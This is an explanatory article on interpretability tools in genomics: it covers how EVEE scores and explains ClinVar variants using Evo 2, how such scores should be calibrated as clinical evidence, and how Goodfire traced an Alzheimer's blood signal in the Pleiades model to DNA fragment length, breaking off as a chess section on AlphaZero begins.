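In April 2026, the Mayo Clinic and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, released EVEE, the Evo Variant Effect Explorer. EVEE uses the internal representations of Evo 2, a DNA model, to give a score and an explanation for each of ClinVar's 4.2 million variants, about half of which are variants of uncertain significance (VUS).

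### Evo 2 and its features

Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Its training included no data on how people's DNA varies, according to Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*. Its predictions about harmful variants therefore come mostly from patterns across species. For example, if a letter is the same in thousands of species, changing it is probably harmful.

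Evo 2 can score a variant without any labels. Researchers measure how much the variant changes the probability the model gives to the sequence. A large drop suggests damage, but this score is not always reliable. *Beyond the Black Box* tested it on 39 variants of ACVRL1, a gene linked to a blood vessel disorder. Evo 2 had an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.935 for AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of missense variants on proteins. Only 11 of the 39 variants were in the benign group, so both figures are imprecise.

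Goodfire and the Arc Institute, which developed Evo 2, have also used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Evo models. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays features that match known genomic concepts in 100 bacterial genomes, many with very high F1 scores. The display ranks features by how well they match, so it gives little indication of how many match no known concept. In an early account of this work, Goodfire said that using the features to steer the DNA a model generates was still at an early stage.

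EVEE doesn't use these features. It starts from terms that biologists already have and trains a probe for each one.

### One BRCA1 variant, step by step

An invented variant in BRCA1 can show how EVEE works. It changes the DNA letters TGT to GGT, which gives the protein the amino acid glycine instead of cysteine. In this example, the cysteine helps hold a zinc ion that keeps part of the protein folded. The scores below are also invented, but the steps are the ones EVEE uses.

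Evo 2 computes a vector at every position of the reference sequence, which has the usual letter, and of the variant sequence. EVEE subtracts one set of vectors from the other, which leaves only what the variant changed.

The next step is to combine thousands of positions into one summary. The usual method is to average them, but an average loses track of which properties occurred together. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* gives the example of proteins that attach to RNA only where a certain sequence motif lies inside a loop. Suppose one RNA has the motif and the loop at the same position, and another has them at different positions:

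| | Position 1 (motif, loop) | Position 2 (motif, loop) | Average motif, average loop | Average of motif × loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First RNA | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second RNA | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

The ordinary averages are identical, but multiplying before averaging shows that the protein could attach only to the first RNA. Covariance pooling does this for many pairs of properties at once:

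$$M = \frac{1}{T}(XL)^\top (XR)$$

Here *X* has one row for each of the *T* positions, and *L* and *R* are learned tables that reduce each row to its most useful properties. The result, *M*, is a small table with one number for each pair of properties. EVEE's main probe turns this table into a pathogenicity score, which might be 0.97 for the BRCA1 variant.

The score says nothing about how the variant causes harm, so EVEE has other probes that predict known annotations, such as binding sites, protein domains and splice sites (where the cell cuts and rejoins RNA). These probes learned from reference sequences. EVEE runs them on both versions of the sequence and subtracts. The BRCA1 variant might give these results:

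| Annotation | Reference | Variant | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding site | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Protein domain | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
| Splice site | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.01 |

This list of shifts is called the disruption profile. Goodfire's code, reproduced on Glama's *get_variant_disruptions* page, covers 325 annotations, leaves out shifts smaller than 0.001 and ranks the rest by size, regardless of direction.

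Finally, a language model receives the profile, the pathogenicity score and information about the gene, and writes an explanation. It might write that the variant probably disrupts a binding site and destabilises the surrounding domain. Goodfire shows an example for a real BRCA1 variant, with an explanation written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Because EVEE works from DNA, it can also score variants that don't change an amino acid. AlphaMissense can't, so it misses variants that cause disease by disrupting splicing or gene regulation.

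### How much of the 0.997 comes from easy cases

The current preprint of *EVEE* reports an overall AUROC of 0.997 on 833,000 single-letter variants from ClinVar. (An earlier version, by Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, reported the same AUROC on 839,000.) The AUROC was 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although the probe's training data contained none.

Part of such a score can come from telling easy types of variant apart. A nonsense variant cuts a protein short and usually ruins it, while a synonymous variant leaves the protein's amino acids unchanged and is usually harmless. A table of the genetic code is enough to distinguish these two types. Missense variants are harder to classify because some ruin the protein and others barely affect it.

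Suppose that 80% of the pathogenic variants in a test are nonsense, 80% of the benign ones are synonymous, and the rest are missense. A classifier puts every nonsense variant at the top and every synonymous one at the bottom. AUROC compares random pairs of one pathogenic and one benign variant, and both are missense in only 20% × 20%, or 4%, of pairs. The classifier gets all the other pairs right, so:

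$$\text{overall AUROC} = 0.96 + 0.04 \times \text{missense AUROC}$$

| Missense AUROC | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 0.980 |
| 0.8 | 0.992 |
| 0.925 | 0.997 |

ClinVar's actual mixture of variants is different, so 0.925 is not an estimate for EVEE. Goodfire reports that its probe beats existing tools within different types of variant as well as overall. But a doctor assessing a missense variant needs the figure for missense variants, which could be much lower than the overall one.

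MAPS applies EVEE's method to a protein model. In the research notes *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, ching-goodfire tested it on 12,565 missense variants in proteins unrelated to those in its training data. An AUROC of 0.9482 is good, but at a cutoff of 0.5 MAPS missed 15% of the pathogenic variants and wrongly flagged 9% of the benign ones. The notes describe it as a ranking tool, not a clinical classifier.

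An earlier test in the same notes included new probes on both the protein model and Evo 2. On 9,841 missense variants, AlphaMissense scored 0.963 and REVEL, a tool that combines other predictors, scored 0.949. Every new probe scored lower. Neither test included EVEE's released probe, and the older tools may have trained on some of these variants, but the results are still a reason for caution about the claim that EVEE outperforms those tools on missense variants.

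### Recognising the gene instead of the variant

A probe can use the gene as a shortcut, just as an image classifier can use the ruler in skin photographs. Suppose gene A has 90 pathogenic variants and 10 benign ones, and gene B has 10 pathogenic and 90 benign. A probe that scores every variant in A as 1 and every variant in B as 0 has an overall AUROC of 0.90. Within either gene, its AUROC is 0.5, so it would be useless to a doctor who already knows which gene the variant is in.

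According to the MAPS notes, this is the main shortcut in predicting missense variants, so the tests used unrelated proteins. The notes also give a median within-protein AUROC of 0.966 across the 161 proteins that had at least 20 test variants and both kinds of label, but 19 of these proteins scored below 0.8. MSH2, in which pathogenic variants raise the risk of bowel cancer, scored 0.88. A doctor should therefore ask how well a tool works in the patient's gene as well as overall.

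### Labels that already depend on predictors

ClinVar's labels are not fully independent of the tools that researchers test on them. Chen and colleagues point out that laboratories have used predictors to help classify most variants. Suppose a laboratory has almost enough evidence to call a variant likely pathogenic, and a high REVEL score provides the rest. ClinVar then lists the variant as likely pathogenic. If EVEE also gives the variant a high score, the agreement counts as a success for EVEE, but it may only show that EVEE and REVEL respond to the same evolutionary pattern.

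Laboratory measurements give a more independent test. Pearce and colleagues report that EVEE's probe also works on deep mutational scanning data for BRCA1 and three other genes. NVIDIA's *Zero-shot prediction of BRCA1 variant effects with Evo 2* uses a dataset of this kind, in which Findlay and colleagues measured how 3,893 single-letter variants affect BRCA1's function. The measurements don't depend on REVEL or any other predictor, but they show function in a laboratory, not disease in a patient.

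Another solution is to use only labels that don't depend on predictors. ClinGen's expert panels review genes and variants, and the programme records each piece of evidence behind a classification. Chen and colleagues used these records to find variants that experts could classify without any predictor. In 16 genes, the evidence they assigned from REVEL scores agreed with 83% to 100% of those classifications. This would also be a good test for EVEE.

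### Do the explanations explain the score?

Goodfire used a language model to grade EVEE's explanations of 154 ClinVar variants for accuracy, specificity and how well they described the mechanism. Each variant had at least three review stars, meaning that experts had reviewed it unusually thoroughly. Explanations written with the disruption profile averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those written from basic information about the variant alone.

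The comparison is useful because it shows that the profile added something to what the language model may already have learned about well-known genes in training. But some of the gain may have come from the profile giving the model specific terms to mention, since specificity was one of the criteria. Experts also understand well-reviewed variants best, while doctors most need help with the 2 million uncertain ones.

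Language models may also be unreliable for assessing clinical evidence. *CGBench* (2025) tested language models on clinical genetics papers. The models were comparatively poor at distinguishing weak evidence from strong, and their explanations sometimes did not match those of ClinGen's experts.

Even an accurate explanation may not describe how EVEE reached its score. The pathogenicity probe and the annotation probes are separate, so the profile could list real changes that had no effect on the score. Like the justifications for the drawn trains, it gives a plausible reason, but not necessarily the one behind the answer. The MAPS notes describe a test that used shifts in 18 named annotations from an earlier protein model to predict whether variants were pathogenic. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.669, compared with 0.873 for a score based on the probability the model assigned to each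 variant. Combining the two gave 0.879, so the named annotations added very little.

Some annotation probes may also detect something simpler than their names suggest. In the notes, a probe for active sites, the places where enzymes do their work, had an AUROC of 0.945. A baseline using only the amino acid at each position scored 0.919, because a few amino acids, including cysteine, are common in active sites. Similarly, the binding-site probe in the BRCA1 example might drop from 0.80 to 0.20 largely because a cysteine was lost, regardless of what that cysteine did. Researchers could check this by making the same swap at cysteines with no known role. If the probe's score dropped just as far there, the drop in BRCA1 would indicate little more than the loss of a cysteine.

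Probes for a protein's structure did better. The protein model's representations explained 81% of the variation in the number of contacts between an amino acid and its neighbours, while the amino acid's identity alone explained 11%.

A large shift doesn't necessarily indicate disease either. In an example from the notes, a benign variant in the gene GNAS shifted two annotations, including how well evolution has conserved the position, by about five standard deviations. It barely changed the structural annotations, which a pathogenic variant in GNAI1 shifted by six to eight standard deviations.

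A score can also be computed directly from named properties. According to Switzerland Omics (2026), AlphaGenome Atlas scores each variant from 16 biological features, including ones for splicing, gene expression and conservation. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so a doctor can see how much each feature contributed. Part of each weight is the same for all variants, and the rest depends on the variant's combination of features. The same splicing value can therefore count more for one variant than for another, which makes the score harder to check by hand. Still, the score is the sum of the listed contributions, whereas EVEE's profile is shown with its score but isn't used to calculate it.

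### What a score is worth as evidence

A score of 0.97 looks like a 97% chance that the variant is pathogenic, but it could mean almost anything until somebody compares it with known variants. Suppose that 4% of pathogenic missense variants have scores very close to 0.97, and so do 0.5% of benign ones. The score is then eight times as common among pathogenic variants. This figure, 8, is its likelihood ratio, and it updates the odds that the variant is pathogenic:

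$$\text{new odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

If 10% of variants like this one are pathogenic, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A score of 0.97 would raise the odds to 8 to 9, a 47% probability that the variant is pathogenic, so it would still be slightly more likely to be benign.

Laboratories in many countries classify variants under the ACMG/AMP rules, named after the American professional bodies for medical genetics and molecular pathology that wrote them. The rules give each type of evidence a code, such as PP3 for computer predictions that a variant is pathogenic and BP4 for predictions that it is benign. The 2015 rules treated both as "supporting", the weakest level of evidence.

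Tavtigian and colleagues later showed that the rules roughly fit a calculation with likelihood ratios. With a prior of 10%, the strongest single piece of evidence has a ratio of 350. Each step down takes the square root, and laboratories can count the result in points:

| Strength of evidence | Points | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being pathogenic on this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.1 | 19% |
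| Moderate | 2 | 4.3 | 32% |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 68% |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 97% |

For *n* points in total, the likelihood ratio is:

$$350^{\,n/8}$$

Six points give a ratio of about 81. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability, which is enough for "likely pathogenic". Ten points give a probability of about 99%, enough for "pathogenic". Evidence that a variant is benign counts as negative points.

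### Calibrating a predictor

Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, worked out how many points a tool's scores should receive. They used 11,834 missense variants that ClinVar had classified, leaving out variants known to be in the tools' training data. For each score, they compared how common pathogenic and benign variants were in a narrow window around it. A score counted as moderate evidence, for example, only if the ratio was high enough at that score and every higher one, after allowing for statistical error.

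The narrow window matters because if researchers averaged over all scores above 0.7, the many clear cases near 1 could make a score of 0.71 look like strong evidence.

Pejaver and colleagues estimated a lower prior, 4.41%, from rare missense variants in the general population. Six points still give a probability of about 90%, because the lower prior requires higher ratios at each level of evidence, from 2.4 for supporting to 1,124 for very strong.

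Of the 13 tools tested, four could provide strong evidence that a variant is pathogenic: BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4. A REVEL score of at least 0.644 counts as supporting evidence, at least 0.773 as moderate and at least 0.932 as strong. Thresholds recommended by the tools' developers did much worse. The recommended cutoff of 20 for CADD, a widely used tool, labelled 65% of rare missense variants in the general population as damaging. The likelihood ratio at that score was only 0.16, which makes it moderate evidence that a variant is benign, but laboratories had been using it as evidence that a variant is pathogenic.

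### Adding up the evidence for the BRCA1 variant

The ClinGen panel for BRCA1 and BRCA2 uses BayesDel, according to Ramadane-Morchadi, Rotenberg and colleagues, in *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants*. Suppose the invented variant has a BayesDel score of 0.35. Pejaver and colleagues count scores from 0.27 up to 0.50 as moderate evidence. Under the general rules, a laboratory might have:

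- 1 point because the variant is absent from databases of the general population (code PM2)
- 2 points because it is in an important part of the protein (PM1)
- 2 points for the BayesDel score (PP3)

The total is 5 points, or a probability of 81%, so the variant is still a VUS. (A real laboratory would follow the panel's own rules for BRCA1 where they differ.)

Adding points for EVEE's score of 0.97 would count much of the same evidence twice, because BayesDel and EVEE both use information about which positions evolution has conserved. If EVEE's score had been calibrated as in the example above, it would also be worth 2 points, and the total of 7 would give 95%. Pejaver and colleagues advise laboratories to choose one tool before they see any scores, rather than search through several for the strongest result.

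The disruption profile can't add the missing point either. Pejaver and colleagues advise against combining predictions of how a missense variant causes damage, such as making a protein unstable, with other missense predictors. The BRCA1 variant has also already reached their limit of 4 points for PP3 and PM1 combined, which they set because a tool may give a high score for the same reason that the position counts as important.

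New information would help. For example, the variant might gain a point if relatives with cancer also carry it and relatives without cancer don't. The total would then be 6, and the laboratory could report the variant as likely pathogenic. Her doctor could discuss screening and surgery based on that report.

EVEE may make double counting easier, because its data include scores from AlphaMissense, REVEL, CADD and other tools. One user's notes, STRC Wiki's *EVEE (Evo Variant Effect Explorer)*, quote a result for one variant as "3/7 benign (supports BP4)". If EVEE does count votes like this, it should not present them as BP4 evidence without calibrating the combination. Pejaver and colleagues combined three common tools at their recommended cutoffs, and no combination reached even supporting evidence for PP3.

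### Different thresholds for different genes

Pejaver and colleagues used the same thresholds for every gene. However, Chen and colleagues estimated the prior probability that a variant is pathogenic separately for 648 genes, and found that it ranged from almost 0% to 32%, with a median of 5%. These differences matter because a variant with a likelihood ratio of 18.7 has a 28% chance of being pathogenic if the prior is 2%, but an 89% chance if the prior is 30%.

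Chen and colleagues therefore set thresholds for individual genes, using REVEL, AlphaMissense and MutPred2. The benefit was clearest for MSH2, where the share of known variants that received evidence in the right direction from REVEL rose from 53% with the general thresholds to 93% with thresholds set for that gene. Some scores that counted as evidence of disease under the general thresholds were no more common among pathogenic MSH2 variants than among benign ones.

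Across genes and tools, the median share of variants that received any evidence rose from 68% to 80%. Chen and colleagues also replaced the computer evidence for 787 variants that expert panels had classified with their own evidence from REVEL. The number of VUS fell from 135 to 103, and no variant moved between the pathogenic and benign sides.

Only 132 genes had enough known variants for this, about 3% of the genes linked to disease. For the others, Chen and colleagues grouped parts of proteins that had similar patterns of scores, which raised the share of variants with evidence to 74%. But with REVEL, the share of known pathogenic variants that received evidence of being pathogenic was 11 percentage points lower than with the general thresholds. Patients with those variants might wait longer for a diagnosis, although fewer benign variants would be mistaken for pathogenic ones. The study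 is a preprint and did not include EVEE.

### What EVEE would need before clinical use

In its account of EVEE, Goodfire does not report any calibration to PP3 or BP4, or any test in which clinical geneticists used EVEE's scores or explanations. Goodfire describes the scores and explanations as hypotheses that need expert review or experiments. So for now, EVEE is better suited to choosing which variants to investigate than to classifying them.

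Calibration looks feasible. The method of Pejaver and colleagues works for any tool and any type of variant, and the data release for *EVEE* (2026) includes scores for 4,252,870 variants. Researchers would have to exclude the variants used to train EVEE's probe, perhaps by using only variants classified in ClinVar after the training data was collected. They would also need separate thresholds for each type of variant. Otherwise, the many high-scoring nonsense variants could make a high score look like stronger evidence for a missense variant than it is.

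Calibration would show how strong the score is as evidence, but not whether the explanations help geneticists. To test the explanations, researchers could give two groups of geneticists the same variants, show the disruption profile to only one group, and compare how well each group's classifications agree with evidence that arrives later. Including some variants with misleading profiles would be useful, since a fluent explanation could make a geneticist less likely to question a wrong score.

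The explanations are also limited because EVEE's probes can name only mechanisms that biologists have already annotated, and calibration can't fix this. If the BRCA1 variant caused disease in some unknown way, EVEE would still rank the shifts in its 325 annotations, and the language model could still use them to write an explanation, which might sound as convincing as a correct one. Goodfire suggests using sparse autoencoders to look for unnamed mechanisms. Researchers would then have to work out what each feature measures, as they did for an unexpected signal in a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood.

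## Alzheimer's disease in blood: turning an internal feature into a measurable rule

Goodfire found the unexpected signal in Pleiades, Prima Mente's model of DNA fragments in blood. Nine features were behind most of the model's Alzheimer's diagnoses, and all nine tracked fragment length, which a sequencing laboratory can measure without the model. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes how Goodfire found these features and turned the finding into a formula with 11 inputs. The researchers could test the formula on only 25 new people, so the finding is promising but not yet proven.

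### DNA fragments in blood

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. The lengths of these fragments depend partly on how the cell packed its DNA. DNA winds around spools of protein, and enzymes can cut the exposed stretches between spools more easily than the DNA on them. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* (2026), about 147 letters of DNA wrap around each spool and another protein protects about 20 more. The most common length is therefore about 167 letters. Fragments from tumours are generally shorter, and researchers already use fragment length to look for cancer.

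DNA also carries methyl groups, small chemical tags that help control genes. The pattern of these tags (methylation) differs between cell types, so it gives clues about which cells a fragment came from. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation, and Goodfire's researchers expected methylation to be the main signal in Pleiades too.

The largest version of Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing a letter of DNA or a methyl group. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente added a classifier and trained it on DNA fragments in blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of the disease, and the others were similar in age and sex. The classifier uses only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. It combines the representations of each region's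 fragments into one vector, then combines the regions' vectors into one for the person.

Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* reports an AUROC of 0.82 for this system. The trade magazine GEN reports a "success rate" of 89% for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, but doesn't explain what counts as a success.

### Tracing the diagnosis to nine features

Goodfire's researchers first trained probes on Pleiades' last layer, which supplies the classifier's input. The probes accurately predicted a fragment's length and methylation, but were worse at predicting which part of the genome it came from. They did not show which of this information the classifier relied on.

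To find that out, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and applied gradient attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a diagnosis. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature became slightly more active. A common version of the method multiplies the gradient by the feature's activation:

$$\text{contribution of feature } i \approx h_i \times \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_i}$$

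Here *h_i* is the feature's activation and *s* is the classifier's score for Alzheimer's. Suppose feature A has an activation of 10 and each extra unit would raise the score by 0.01, so its contribution is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Feature B has an activation of 3, but each extra unit would raise the score by 0.2, so its contribution is 0.6. B matters more to the diagnosis although it is less active. A feature's total for a person is the sum of its contributions over all of that person's fragments.

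Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. They were easier to interpret than the protein features that match no database entry, because researchers already had each fragment's length to compare them with.

Attribution is weaker evidence than an intervention because a gradient describes only small changes. If the classifier is already almost certain, a slight change in a feature may hardly affect the score, even if removing the feature would change it noticeably. Researchers could check this by switching off the nine features and measuring how far accuracy falls. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* says that its researchers switched off the main signals to look for subtler ones, but gives no results.

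The correlation with length could also be indirect. A longer fragment has room for more methyl groups, for example, so a feature that counted methyl groups would tend to rise with length. Researchers could test this by comparing fragments of equal length with different numbers of methyl groups.

The researchers also examined how Pleiades represents fragments of different lengths. When they reduced the representations to three dimensions, the fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length. The curvature changed around certain lengths, including 147 and 167, which suggests that Pleiades represents some lengths more precisely than others. Goodfire describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so it isn't clear what happens there. The researchers used these lengths to choose what to measure next.

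### Eleven measurements and a formula

If fragment length carries the signal, a simple formula based on length should also detect the disease. The researchers chose seven measures, including the mean, the median and the share of fragments shorter than the 147 letters wrapped around a spool. They calculated each one in 354 regions, which gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate measurements per person.

They then replaced each value with its rank among that person's 354 regions, to reduce differences caused by how laboratories handled the samples. Suppose the mean lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 172, so their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. If a laboratory's method made every fragment seem 5 letters shorter, the ranks would stay the same. If only the second region's mean fell, to 158, the ranks would become 2, 1 and 3. The formula can therefore detect a change in some regions relative to others, but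 not a change that affects all regions equally.

With 2,478 candidates and only 81 people, some measurements will differ between patients and controls by chance, so the researchers repeated the selection on 100 bootstrap samples. They drew the people in each sample at random from the original group, allowing repeats, so a sample of 81 would contain about 51 different people. Only 11 measurements were selected in at least 90 of the 100 samples.

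This removes measurements that depend on a few unusual people, but it would not remove a chance difference across the whole group, because every sample comes from the same 81 people.

The 11 measurements went into a logistic regression, which gives each one a weight and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 r_1 + \dots + b_{11} r_{11})}}$$

The *r* values are the ranks, and the *b* values are numbers learned from the 81 people. For example, if the total in the brackets is 0.8, the estimated probability of Alzheimer's is 69%. A laboratory could calculate this probability from sequencing data without running Pleiades, and a biologist could see which regions raised it. EVEE's explanations, by contrast, list changes that are not used to calculate its score.

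The measure of very short fragments appeared among the 11 more often than expected. Some of the selected regions are near known Alzheimer's risk genes, but Goodfire says further work is needed to find out whether they control those genes.

The formula is a simplified replacement for Pleiades. It learned to predict people's diagnoses, so it could be about as accurate as Pleiades while making mistakes on different people. A doctor could use it to check a length-based diagnosis, but it may not explain every diagnosis Pleiades makes.

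### What a test on 25 people can show

The researchers tested the formula on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the Oxford group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. They also used the same selection procedure to build formulas from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from:

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
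| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are wide because each person has a large effect on the result. Suppose the 25 people were 12 patients and 13 controls, giving 156 patient-control pairs. An AUROC of 0.78 means that the patient scored higher in about 122 of them. If one patient moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, 13 pairs would change and the AUROC would fall by 0.08. That is more than the difference in AUROC between using length alone and using all three types of measurement, so the apparent benefit of combining them could easily be luck.

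Goodfire also claims that length generalises better than methylation. The difference of 0.23 is large, but the two intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. Overlap doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. The better question is whether the interval for the difference itself includes zero, which depends on the standard error of the difference:

$$s_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2r s_1 s_2}$$

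Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard errors of the two AUROCs, roughly 0.10 and 0.13 judging by the widths of their intervals. The correlation *r* is positive if a sample of people that raises one method's AUROC tends to raise the other's too. If *r* is 0, the difference is between about −0.09 and 0.55, so methylation could be better. If *r* is 0.6, the range is about 0.02 to 0.44, which favours length. Goodfire does not give an interval for the difference, so the published figures suggest that length generalises better but do not establish it.

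They also do not show that methylation is useless, since its interval reaches 0.79. *Circulating neuron-derived cfDNA for blood-based detection of Alzheimer's and other neurodegenerative conditions* (2026) used methylation to identify DNA from neurons, and found more of it in people with Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and ALS than in controls. However, the people with these diseases or mild cognitive impairment were on average almost eight years older than the controls, which weakens that result.

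Goodfire's researchers applied their final classifier to a Parkinson's dataset, where its AUROC was 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). They interpret this as evidence that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. The result is evidence against a general signal of brain disease, but a classifier that had learned some quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on Parkinson's. A stronger test would include people with each disease and healthy controls, with one laboratory processing all the samples in the same way.

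### Does the disease change fragment length?

It takes different evidence to show that the model uses fragment length, that fragment length predicts Alzheimer's, and that Alzheimer's changes fragment length. It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the next.

There is fairly good evidence that Pleiades uses length, or something closely tied to it. The probes could detect length, the attribution identified features that track it, and a formula based on length roughly matched the performance reported for Pleiades. Figures from switching off the nine features would strengthen the case.

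The evidence that length predicts Alzheimer's is more tentative. The result on the OPTIMA cohort is probably better than guessing, since its interval starts at 0.56, but it needs repeating in many more people.

The study doesn't show that Alzheimer's changes fragment length. Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability identifies what drives predictions, "not whether those features reflect underlying disease biology or artifacts of data collection".

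The delay between drawing blood and separating out the plasma, the liquid part, could create an artifact. White blood cells left in the tube gradually break down and release their own DNA. If a study's patients gave blood at a busy clinic and its controls gave blood in a research laboratory, the patients' tubes might sit longer. Fragment length would then indicate where someone gave blood, much as a ruler in a skin photograph indicates that a doctor was worried. Researchers can control this delay, and in *Detection of Brain Cancer Using Genome-wide Cell-free DNA Fragmentomes* (2025), they separated the plasma within an hour.

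The OPTIMA result makes an artifact specific to the Oxford samples less likely, but it cannot rule out a factor shared by patients in both cohorts, such as medication or another illness. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* notes that many age-related diseases involve long-term tissue injury and inflammation, which can affect cell-free DNA.

An earlier study, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, found no obvious effect of the disease on overall fragment length. The median fragment was 167 letters long in 35 patients and 165 in 35 controls, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.451). This is compatible with Goodfire's result, because Goodfire's formula ranks regions within each person and ignores overall length. But it means that "Alzheimer's shortens DNA fragments" would be a poor summary of that result.

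A diagnostic test can work even if the disease does not cause the change, as long as the association holds wherever doctors use the test. But a company looking for a drug target needs to know the cause, and Goodfire lists new treatments among the project's possible benefits. According to GEN, Prima Mente is following people over time and collecting both blood and brain tissue, which could help show whether changes in the brain come before changes in the fragments.

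### What a blood test needs

A biomarker is a measurement that indicates something about a person's health. Doctors need three kinds of evidence before they use one to make decisions.

**Analytical validity** means that the test measures what it is supposed to, accurately and repeatably. Two laboratories that receive halves of the same blood sample should get nearly the same 11 ranks. Researchers also need to know how storage, delays and the sequencing machine affect the ranks. For protein tests, del Campo and Blasco-Forniés and their colleagues studied fasting in 16 pairs of samples and long-term freezing in 623 samples. Goodfire's ranking step should help with differences between laboratories, but the study does not report repeated measurements of the same blood.

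**Clinical validity** means that the result reliably indicates the disease in the people who would take the test. A formula with an AUROC of about 0.78 might catch 70% of patients and correctly clear 70% of everyone else. Its value would then depend heavily on where doctors used it:

| 1,000 people tested | With Alzheimer's | Correct positives | False positives | Share of positives that are correct |
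|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a memory clinic | 500 | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| In the general population | 50 | 35 | 285 | 11% |

Existing blood tests set a much higher standard. According to O'Sullivan (2026), in *FDA clears 2 new Alzheimer's blood tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared four, all of which measure proteins. One of them, PrecivityAD2, estimates whether the brain contains amyloid plaques, the protein deposits associated with Alzheimer's. ynet's *לראשונה*, a news report in Hebrew, gives figures from the maker's study of 1,142 people with signs of cognitive decline. Plaques were present in 97.6% of those with a positive result and absent in 93.1% of those with a negative one. About 17% received a less certain "likely positive" result, which was right 77.3% of the time.

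These figures aren't directly comparable with Goodfire's. The PrecivityAD2 study checked for plaques with brain scans or spinal fluid, while the Oxford group had clinical diagnoses, some of which may have been wrong.

**Clinical utility** means that using the test leads to better care. A test can predict disease and still not be worth giving to everyone. *A new blood test may predict Alzheimer’s risk* (LaMotte, 2026) describes a study in which healthy older adults with high levels of the protein p-tau217 had a 38% greater chance of early signs of dementia over five years, but p-tau217 tests are not recommended for healthy people. A British trial called ADAPT is studying whether the test helps people at memory clinics who already have symptoms. EMJ's *NHS Clinics Launch Alzheimer’s Blood Test Trial* gives the trial's size as 1,100 people at 20 clinics.

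Fragment length would also have to give doctors information that the protein tests don't. It might, since *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, the 2025 preprint that introduced the model, reports its best results from combining Pleiades with protein measurements. But those results are for the full model, and the 11-measurement formula might add less.

### The search for a larger test

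In January, Goodfire said that validation in larger cohorts was under way, and in a separate account of the project it promised a publication on the biomarkers. Neither Goodfire nor Prima Mente seems to have published the results by early October 2026. The abstract of a 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, mentions cell-free DNA but gives no result for Alzheimer's.

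The closest thing to a larger test is SANDBOX, a study of people referred to British memory clinics. MediWales' *Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia opens in Wales* (2025) reports that Prima Mente sponsors the study, Imperial College London leads it, and the goal is to enrol 1,000 patients. The study is still expanding, and NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* lists the Edinburgh site as in setup, with a start date of September 2026.

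A study of that size could remove much of the uncertainty. A confidence interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of people, so studying 1,000 people instead of 25 would make it about six times narrower. If the AUROC stayed at 0.78, the interval would run from about 0.75 to 0.81.

However, it is unclear whether SANDBOX will test fragment length. *Project SANDBOX*, the official summary from the UK Health Research Authority, mentions p-tau217, "epigenetic markers", online memory tests and AI, but not length. For a fair test, the researchers would need to fix the 11 measurements and their weights in advance, calculate each person's score without knowing the diagnosis, and compare it with brain scans or spinal fluid. They could then check whether adding the score to p-tau217 improves the diagnosis, which a memory clinic would need to know before paying for blood sequencing.

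## Chess: teaching grandmasters concepts that have no name

The fragment-length signal in blood was unexpected, but researchers already knew how to measure it. In chess, researchers have gone further and looked inside a program for concepts that experts have no word for. Chess suits this search because people can test an unnamed idea by playing it out.

The program is AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by making it play against itself. It plays better than any human. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible sequences of moves, called lines, and choose a move.

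### Concepts that players already name

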